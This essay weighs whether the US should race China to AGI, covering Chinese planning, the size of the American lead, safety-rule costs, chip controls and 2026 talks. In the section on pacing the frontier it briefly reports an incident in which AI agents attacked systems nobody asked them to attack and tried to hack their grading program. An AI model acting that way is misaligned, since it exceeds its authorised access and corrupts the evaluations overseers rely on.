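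The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence both for and against treating the United States as a single actor. The two fought in court, so they were not acting as one. But Hegseth's threat to force the company to provide its model shows how a government might eventually take control of what a company has built.

### What security language has achieved

The fear of the CCP does not depend on trusting Palantir or OpenAI. Anyone can read China's rules, and according to War on the Rocks, they have so far treated the safety of AI models mainly as a matter of regime security. If permanent rule by the Party would be terrible, that remains true even when companies use the prospect to sell software.

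National security arguments have also produced policies that some safety advocates wanted. In 2021 a national commission led by Schmidt warned about China's progress and recommended stricter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration introduced broad controls the following year. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, was one of the people behind them. Members of Congress could understand why America might not want to sell a rival the best chips even if they had never heard of alignment. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* describes a hearing at which Congressman John Moolenaar defended this policy by saying that America must keep a "decisive lead".

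The chip controls probably hold Chinese companies back. Feith, who supports them, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Talk of national security can also persuade a company to protect its models from theft, which would be wise even without a race.

Safety advocates who won support for chip controls by talking about the race with China also helped to popularise an argument that the Trump administration later used against regulation. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said that DeepSeek's new model proved Trump right, because the order had hampered American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. He also argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Both Biden's officials and Trump's wanted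 to beat China, but Trump's used that aim to justify removing safety rules and selling more chips.

### Would it help to name the regime?

Saying "the CCP" or "Xi" instead of "China" is more accurate, and it fits the impartial argument, which counts Chinese citizens among the people at risk. Its main benefit is clearer thinking, because someone who says Xi should not control a superintelligence has to explain why, and a listener can then ask who should control it instead.

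A policy can discriminate against Chinese people even when its supporters name the Chinese Communist Party as the threat. In 2021 Senator Tom Cotton warned that the Party was exploiting the openness of American universities. But the bill he was promoting, the Secure Campus Act, would have barred Chinese nationals from receiving visas for graduate study in science and technology, including students who wanted to leave China because they hated its government.

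Companies can also exploit the argument that AI safety is a national contest. OpenAI has already referred to "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" in a submission to the White House to support its request for looser copyright rules.

Stating America's aim more precisely could also make a race more likely. Chinese leaders might tolerate an American wish to have better technology than China, much as they tolerate competition in cars or aircraft. If Americans said instead that the aim was to keep Xi from power, he might conclude that they wanted to overthrow him. As Shih says, the Party is already terrified of losing power through AI, so the more precise statement might frighten the leaders whose restraint America needs.

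Americans might do better to name what they fear, and say that nobody should be able to use AI to rule permanently or to dominate other countries. This principle would apply to Xi, but also to an American president with an obedient robot army and a company head with secretly loyal models. It would probably win fewer votes in Congress than a warning about China, and Chinese officials might dismiss it as propaganda. They would have more reason to believe it if America accepted limits on its own use of AI that they could check.

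## Whether China is racing to AGI

The case for hurrying to AGI assumes that a rival is racing or soon will be. "China" in that argument can mean the Communist Party's central leadership, a city government or a company such as DeepSeek, and they want different things. A government can also spend heavily on AI without trying to reach AGI first.

### What China's leaders have planned

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and government. Its target is more than 90 percent take-up of AI devices and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026) describes the goal more broadly, as having AI in 90 percent of the economy by 2030. The State Council set no date for AGI.

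China's legislature approved the *15th Five-Year Plan*, which covers the years to 2030, in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. But only half a sentence is about general AI. After encouraging work on agents, robots and swarms, the planners call for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

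China's 15th Five-Year Plan contains the first mention of AGI in a major national policy document since a Politburo session in 2023, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan's word "exploring" suggests that officials have neither a date nor a method in mind. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* also suggests that officials may doubt that today's approach of building ever larger models is the only route to AGI. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", without the comparison to human intelligence that English speakers expect.

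Premier Li Qiang left AGI out of his annual work report the same month. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, concludes that China's leaders think AGI is worth researching but not urgent enough to include in a one-year plan.

The five-year plan has a second, less noticed reference under brain science, where the English translation lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" that China will build. This fits a 2023 finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had experts assess Chinese scientific papers and concluded that China was working toward AGI, as it claimed. Americans who watch only for enormous language models could therefore miss some of the work. However, the same list includes nuclear fusion and a programme for defending the Earth against asteroids, so the brain project's inclusion is weak evidence of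 urgency.

Specialists disagree even about the tone of the plan. In Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentator finds it "remarkably subdued" about AI. Chorzempa points to military phrases such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and thinks the plan has striking similarities to the White House's. Both have a point, because the planners are forceful about chips, machine tools and basic software, where they want "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs, but they want only exploration of general AI.

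Chinese leaders' speeches in 2026 don't describe a race to AGI either. In July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and he urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Ma (2026) notes in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* that his presence was a sign that Beijing wants AI to be a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. The speech is weak evidence that China isn't racing, because a leader who was secretly racing would probably give the same speech to foreign guests.

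China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned in September that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten the country's political security, VandeHei reports. This fits the fear of losing power that Shih describes.

In an essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke make the fullest case that the state isn't racing. They find that most of the government's influential advisers don't expect AGI soon and regard current methods as promising but probably inadequate. They see no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. They think officials mainly want AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise describes a preference for practical uses over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

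### Companies with bigger ambitions than the state

Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI", but that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about achieving it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he hopes to create AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the eventual goal.

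These companies have much less money than their American competitors. In 2025 investors put $12.4 billion into AI companies in China and $285.9 billion into those in the United States, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. That ratio of 23 to 1 exaggerates the gap, because the figures leave out government money and what large companies spend on their own data centres. One of the higher estimates of Chinese government spending on AI in 2025, from Bank of America, is $56 billion. If we add all of that to the Chinese total and nothing to the American one, the American total is still about four times as large.

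Company budgets show a similar gap. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

A Chinese AI company with little money may still be racing as hard as its richer rivals. The government's choices are better evidence, because it could give these companies far more money if it thought AGI was urgent. Its new $138 billion venture capital fund will run for 20 years, an average of about $7 billion a year, and will cover several technologies, with robotics among its main targets.

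Chips are the main exception. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make almost everything in the chip supply chain in China. In 2024 the government set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese chips made up 41 percent. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, though making it work commercially will probably take years.

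China's effort to make its own chips is the strongest evidence that it is racing to AGI, since Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. But a country also needs chips for cars, phones and missiles. In 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, China announced a plan to lead the chip industry by 2030. It would probably want its own chips even if nobody had thought of AGI.

### Cities that compete with each other

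Some local governments began using the language of AGI before national planners did. In 2023, Beijing's city government published measures to promote "general AI", including providing developers with more computing power and better training data. An American reader could easily mistake a policy like this for a national plan.

Chinese cities and provinces compete for companies, investment and the approval of their superiors. Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina collection that in recent years many of them rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand. Local officials were racing one another, and half-empty data centres in remote provinces don't bring China much closer to AGI.

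The new five-year plan calls for data centres to be built in a more orderly way, which Schaefer reads as an attempt by the central government to regain control. If the leaders wanted as much computing power as possible, regardless of expense, they would have less reason to restrain local officials. But they might also restrain them in a serious race, because hundreds of small, scattered data centres waste chips that one large laboratory could use.

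### The chips in Hong Kong

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence, though Nvidia makes better ones. A government racing to AGI would probably want as many as it could get.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China built its own chips, AsiaOne reported.

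Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, despite what Bessent's phrase implies, but Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, so about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong that month, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is nearly as many chips as Huawei, China's leading chip designer, expected to make of its newest type in all of 2026. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

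The companies behaved as if they wanted to move faster, and the government stopped them. Leaving 600,000 good chips in storage would be very strange if China's leaders believed that AGI was two years away and would let its first owner dominate the world.

The refusal may hurt China less than it appears to. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s, case by case. Each company reportedly had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A Chinese company can train a model in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and bring the finished model home. Beijing could therefore protect its own chipmakers from Nvidia and still let its best AI companies use some American chips abroad.

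Chinese leaders also have good reason to fear depending on American chips. The US government has changed its chip export rules several times and could cut off supplies again. David Sacks's wish for Chinese AI to run on American chips gives them little reassurance.

### Jobs

China's courts have made it harder for companies to replace workers with AI, and the government has publicised their rulings, as The New York Times reported. Labour arbitrators have ruled similarly. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company had automated the collection of map data and dismissed a man who did this work by hand. The arbitrators decided that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not treat the change as an outside event that justified firing him.

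Decisions like this make AI less profitable. A company that has to keep paying its workers may not want to pay for software meant to replace them, which leaves AI developers with fewer customers. The government accepts this even though it wants businesses to adopt AI quickly. VandeHei puts youth unemployment in China at 19 percent, and angry, unemployed young people are a danger to the Party. The five-year plan also includes measures to retrain workers and help companies keep them.

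The rulings show that social stability can matter more to the Party than rapid adoption of AI. They are weaker evidence about whether China is racing to AGI, because DeepSeek can train a more capable model without anyone losing a job. A government could protect office workers and still spend heavily on a secret laboratory.

### Why the same facts allow two readings

Turning away American chips may mean that China's leaders feel little urgency about AGI, or that they expect a long contest and want to win it without depending on America.

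Suppose, with invented numbers, that three possibilities are equally likely: China's leaders have little interest in AGI, they plan to win a long race with Chinese chips, or they are sprinting to get there first. Suppose also that they would have a 60 percent chance of refusing the H200s if they had little interest, 40 percent if they had a long plan, and only 5 percent if they were sprinting. Once we learn that they refused, the chance of a sprint falls from 33 percent to about 5 percent, while the chance of a long plan rises to about 38 percent and the chance of little interest to 57 percent. The refusal is therefore good evidence against a sprint, but it does little to show which of the other two possibilities is true.

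The long plan is plausible. China is expected to add almost six times as much electricity capacity as the United States over the next five years, and more than half the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went there. If it could also make enough good chips, it would have most of what it needs for a much larger AI programme, and could then choose whether to race. Its leaders may not have decided yet, since independence in chips would be useful to them whether or not they race.

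But even China's long plan gives America only a weak reason to hurry now. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". If AGI is two or three years away, a supply chain that matures in the 2030s will come too late to win the race. If AGI is much further off, the plan could work, but skipping safety tests today would gain America very little. The plan is a better reason for America to invest in electricity and factories.

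A supporter of racing can reply that a Chinese company might build AGI first without help from a state project. DeepSeek has done a great deal with limited computing power, and Chinese laboratories are only some months behind. If one of them built AGI, the Party could then take control of it, even if it had never planned to. This is a serious possibility, so a Chinese lead could be dangerous even without a state race. It would justify watching the companies closely, but it wouldn't show that the Chinese government was willing to sacrifice safety to beat America.

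### What would show a change

The clearest sign that China is racing to AGI would be a single national project. China has brought its best scientists together under central command before, in the "two bombs, one satellite" programme to build nuclear weapons and a satellite. Xi has praised that kind of mobilisation but hasn't ordered one for AGI. If the government moved leading researchers from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot into one organisation and stopped them from publishing, that would be strong evidence that its goal was more than modernising factories.

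Secrecy would be a warning sign that China was racing to AGI, even if its AI work weren't combined into a single project. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI development doesn't yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies still give away many of their best models, with Xi's encouragement, which doesn't fit a plan to dominate the world with them. But a company might stop giving its models away because it wanted to charge for them, so one closed model wouldn't be strong evidence of a race.

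State pooling of computing power is easier to misread as a sign of a race to AGI, because China is already doing it. The five-year plan calls for a national system to monitor computing power and decide where to use it. Schaefer explains that the system is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Thousands of hospitals and small businesses could share such a network without anyone building AGI. It would be different if the government took chips from ordinary users and gave them to one laboratory for a giant training run.

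The planners also want to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Approval for one would be relevant to whether China is racing to AGI, but who uses the cluster would matter more than its size.

Some signs that China was racing to AGI would be easy to check. Li's next annual work report is due in March 2027, and an AGI target with a date would be a sharp break from the last one. Beijing could also suddenly let in the H200s from Hong Kong. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes pressure from Chinese leaders on AI companies to use domestic hardware. If the leaders dropped that pressure for the most advanced laboratories, they would be putting speed ahead of independence for the first time. It would be more worrying still if the government let those laboratories skip its own security tests.

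A secret Chinese project could go unnoticed for a while, especially if it looked like an ordinary cloud-computing business, but hiding its data centres for long would be as hard as hiding American ones.

### How America could bring it about

American policy can make an existing Chinese ambition more urgent, as it did with chips. China had wanted to make its own chips for decades, but Chan thinks two rounds of American restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from Taiwan's best chip factories, and the Biden administration imposed chip controls in 2022 and 2023. Chinese officials who had treated self-sufficiency as one goal among many then made it a priority.

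The same could happen with AGI. If China's leaders wanted a larger programme, the half sentence in the five-year plan would be enough to justify it. An American Manhattan Project would be an obvious reason to start. Chinese leaders who doubted that AGI was near might change their minds if they saw the American government take over its best laboratories and classify their research. They could judge America's commitment by its spending rather than by its speeches about dominance.

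American restrictions could also make China appear to be racing when it isn't. The Commerce Department's November rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If those companies lose access to chips abroad, they will need more of the scarce chips at home, and the Chinese government may have to ration them. Officials in Washington could mistake that rationing for the state pooling of chips that would reveal a race.

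Chinese leaders might also begin a race without provocation. Aschenbrenner predicted that they would "wake up" to AGI. More than two years later, they value AI, but in November 2026 they were still keeping American chips out of China. His prediction may still come true if a Chinese or American model frightens or impresses them enough. America can't prevent that, but it can avoid frightening them through its own actions.

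## How much of the American lead caution would cost

Chinese companies could overtake American ones that slowed down enough, even if the Chinese government isn't racing. How cautious the United States can be without losing its lead depends on how long that lead is and how much of it each precaution would use up.

### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of AI capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

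The answer depends heavily on the test. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 with results from 35 tests. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But the list included no serious mathematics, and on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, K3 did worse than an OpenAI model seven months older. A blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated the gap in several ways:

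| Question | Index | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How long ago were American models as good as K3? | Artificial Analysis, which favours short coding tasks and office work | About 1.5 months |
| How long ago were American models as good as K3? | Epoch AI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| How long will the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories take to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April? | Epoch AI | Nearly 9 months |

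The last estimate matters most for deciding whether to pause, because it is an estimate of how long rivals would need to reach what America already has. It is also the least certain, since it assumes that recent trends continue. American companies probably have better models that they haven't released, which would make the real gap longer.

News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. Stanford put it at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent for October. These percentages don't measure how long China would need to catch up. Once a test becomes easy, every good model scores near the top, so a large difference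 in ability can produce only a small difference in scores.

America is further ahead in computing power. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) that it had about ten times as much as China, which he thought was worth one to two years. Chinese chipmakers have increased their output in the year since, but Bessent still thinks their chips are many years behind. If Alexander is roughly right about how much time the extra computing power is worth, Chinese models are closer to American ones than you would expect from China's computing power, perhaps because their developers copy American models and rent American chips abroad.

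### A few days for safety rules

Alexander uses his estimate to argue that the burden of safety rules is far too small to make the United States lose the race. He considers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government if the models could.

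He starts with two non-profits that already do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, and guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might need $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add 0.1 percent to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

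If training costs 2 percent more, a company with a fixed budget can buy about 2 percent less computing power, which reduces a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. If the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold a year, it grows by 2 percent in about five days (365 × ln 1.02 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5.2), so the company trains the same model about five days later.

Alexander's own conversion implies growth of between threefold and tenfold a year, since he says that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. But the result doesn't depend much on the exact rate:

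| Added cost of training | Computing power doubles each year | Grows fourfold | Grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 days | 5 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 25 days | 15 days |
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months | Under 4 months |

Progress has sped up since he wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that holds across the industry, a five-day delay now loses as much progress as a ten-day delay did then. This is still a small part of a lead of several months.

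Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of Alexander's points but rejects his estimate. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, but he thinks the department slows the company by much more than 2.5 percent, because everyone else has to wait for its approval. He also expects rules to multiply, as they did in finance after 2008, and worries that talented young researchers will avoid companies full of compliance staff. A reader who knows many such researchers replied that most of them want to build AGI carefully, and that many had chosen to work at Anthropic.

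Krishnan does not measure this friction, but it could matter more than Alexander's calculation suggests. A higher training bill delays each model by the same few days, so it shortens the lead only once, while friction that slows all research shortens it every year. If rules slowed American companies by 10 percent, the companies would lose more than a month of their lead in the first year and a total of six months over five years. At 2 percent, they would lose about a week a year.

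The two writers agree that some rules would reduce the American lead much more than others. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Alexander thinks such laws could do real damage, because they discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI, and China hopes to win by adopting it faster. A rule that applies only to a few very rich companies doesn't have this effect.

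### A pause costs about as long as it lasts

Alexander's figure of 1 or 2 percent covers running tests, but a test may also show that a model is too dangerous to release. The laws he considers mostly require companies to report such a result. A stricter law might require them to fix the model before releasing it. If there were a 10 percent chance that the fix took three months, the expected delay would be nine days, which is longer than the delay from the tests themselves.

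A planned pause would take even more of the lead. If Chinese companies kept their usual pace, six months without American progress would use up about two thirds of a nine-month lead and all of a five-month one. Krishnan is right that the value of those months depends on what happens next. If progress stays gradual, the country that falls behind may lose some sales and influence. But losing the lead could be permanent if the first company with self-improving AI can soon get far ahead of everyone else.

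*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters for a pause is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down together, not how far behind Chinese models are today. The part of Chinese progress that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data would continue, but the part that depends on American chips and models might not.

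### Spending the lead at the right moment

Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that America can give some of it up to work on alignment. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do some of what those models couldn't, so he thinks researchers could learn much more from an extra month with them.

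Amodei wants developers to slow down now for two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

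That is longer than most estimates of the American lead. America could slow down that much without falling behind only if China slowed down too, either by agreement or because it lacked chips. Amodei wants both. But Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's view that winning matters most. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities America has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Without answers to those questions, nobody can say how much of its lead America could give up.

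Companies' actions are a better test of this idea than their stated intentions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited this in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic has since promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whether or not its competitors do. The evaluators could find that a model is dangerous, but the promise doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping if they do.

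Anthropic can reasonably defend not pausing alone, since another American company might just take its place. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He rejects a general pause but wants laws that limit how fast AI may improve itself. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

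In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race. If everyone slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. This is a good reason to let someone other than the leading company decide the pace, though it doesn't make Amodei's proposal wrong.

METR's estimate suggests that American companies could soon be able to pause for much longer without losing their lead. Suppose an American company starts six months ahead and works at double speed for a year, while its Chinese rival continues at the old speed. The American company makes two years' worth of progress and its rival makes one, so the gap grows to 18 months. The American company could then stop for a year and still be six months ahead.

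That would be close to Aschenbrenner's plan, but the same speed-up would bring dangerous models sooner. The rival might speed up too. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched one of Anthropic's best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster. METR's estimate also covers only tasks with clear goals, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

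A company that won't give up a month of a six-month lead may not give up a month of an 18-month lead either. A law that made every American company slow down at the same point would at least remove the fear of losing to another American company.

### Keeping chips out of China

America can also protect its lead by slowing China down, and Alexander thinks chip policy affects that lead far more than safety rules do. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if America sold China advanced chips freely. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a fall in America's total advantage from ten times to two would shorten its lead by about 14 months,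 compared with five days for the safety rules.

He therefore finds it odd that some people oppose safety rules because of China but support selling it chips. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Few of the chips have reached the mainland, mainly because Beijing has kept them out.

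The department changed direction in November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the older controls on physical exports didn't prevent. A new rule restricts chip sales to data centres that serve companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires extra licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Officials wrote that the rule would make it harder for these companies to train advanced "Super Intelligence (SI)" models, their term for AI of any kind.

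The rule may already be having an effect. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rule is also helping to delay GLM-5.5, the next model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months. These are early forecasts, and Chinese companies may find other chips. But even a two-month delay would help America more than skipping every safety test on Alexander's list.

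Governments don't always enforce such rules promptly. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed acting against the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### Do the controls backfire?

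Paul Triolo, who studies China's technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that the controls have been a mistake. He says they have disrupted the chip industry at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving Nvidia and others with less to spend on research. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals, which foreign carmakers need. The controls also gave Huawei and other Chinese companies a reason to build their own complete chip industry. Some supporters of the controls expect them to take a decade to produce a clear advantage, but Triolo replies that AGI could arrive well before then.

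Two of his other objections matter more for safety. Safety rules cannot work worldwide without China, and he thinks American hostility makes an agreement with China impossible. He also fears that Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan, when they otherwise would not have, if they believed that American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made there.

Alexander expects China to build its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones, because it has long wanted to avoid depending on foreign technology. He also doubts that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient, since engineers in both countries already try to waste as little computing power as possible. He notes that people who say scarcity strengthens China never recommend it for America.

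Events since Triolo wrote have weakened some of his case. The delays at Moonshot and Z.AI suggest that the controls do slow Chinese companies, even if they also encourage Chinese chipmakers. And Trump and Xi still had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen after the November rule, so the controls haven't ended talks about AI. Triolo could still be right that the controls make a serious agreement harder to reach.

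His warning about Taiwan is harder to answer, because a longer American lead could increase the danger. Chinese leaders might feel more desperate if they expected to lose by two years than if they expected to lose by six months. Any assessment of chip controls should therefore weigh the months gained against some added risk of war.

### Guarding the models

If thieves steal a country's best model, the country immediately loses its lead in that model, however fast it was moving. Companies can reduce this risk by protecting their weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Alexander points out that safety advocates have done much of the work on this protection. SB 53 requires large companies to disclose how they secure unreleased weights, so a law that supposedly slows America down may also help it stay ahead. The location tags that safety advocates want on chips would also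 make chip smuggling harder.

Krishnan thinks this benefit is small, because companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars and he sees little sign that Chinese progress depends on stealing them.

The American government has done less about weights than about chips. In January 2025 it introduced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies were due to comply. Export licensing would not have stopped spies from stealing weights anyway.

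### Do American models pull Chinese ones along?

Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, without stealing them. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reporters who reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) adds that the practice could undercut the chip controls, because it gives Chinese developers some of what American computing power has produced.

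Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from copying. Anthropic says that its Chinese rivals are closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*), but it has a commercial interest in this explanation. scaling01 found that since about autumn 2025, Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but the same thing would happen if following were easier than leading, or if Chinese developers had trained their models specifically for well-known tests.

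If copying matters a lot, faster American progress speeds up Chinese developers too. But an American pause wouldn't stop them, because they could keep copying the American models already on the market. Copying could help them catch up, though it would be much less useful for getting ahead.

How much of its lead America loses by pausing therefore depends partly on which models its companies have already released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that America is seven months ahead and pauses for six months. If Chinese developers can copy the best American model, they make six months' worth of progress and the lead shrinks to one month. If the company is still testing that model and hasn't released it, they might make only three months' worth, and the lead shrinks to four. A company that tests a model for longer before selling it loses some revenue, but it also delays rivals from copying the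 model.

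## Whether the two governments can restrain themselves together

If America pauses for six months while China continues, it loses much of its lead. If both pause, the lead stays about the same, and researchers in both countries get six more months to work on safety. America would no longer have to choose between racing and letting China win. The two governments reached several agreements about AI in 2026, but none of them slows AI development in either country.

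### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration took up AI safety in May 2026, when Bessent said during a summit in Beijing that the two countries would establish a protocol for it. He thought the talks were possible because America was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). If he meant this, American interest in an agreement might fade as China caught up, even though an agreement would be most useful in a close race.

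On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip controls, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

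At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. The White House used "Super Intelligence" throughout and said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese government used "AI".

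Within days, officials described different ambitions for the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to America but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance (Xinhua, 2026, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*).

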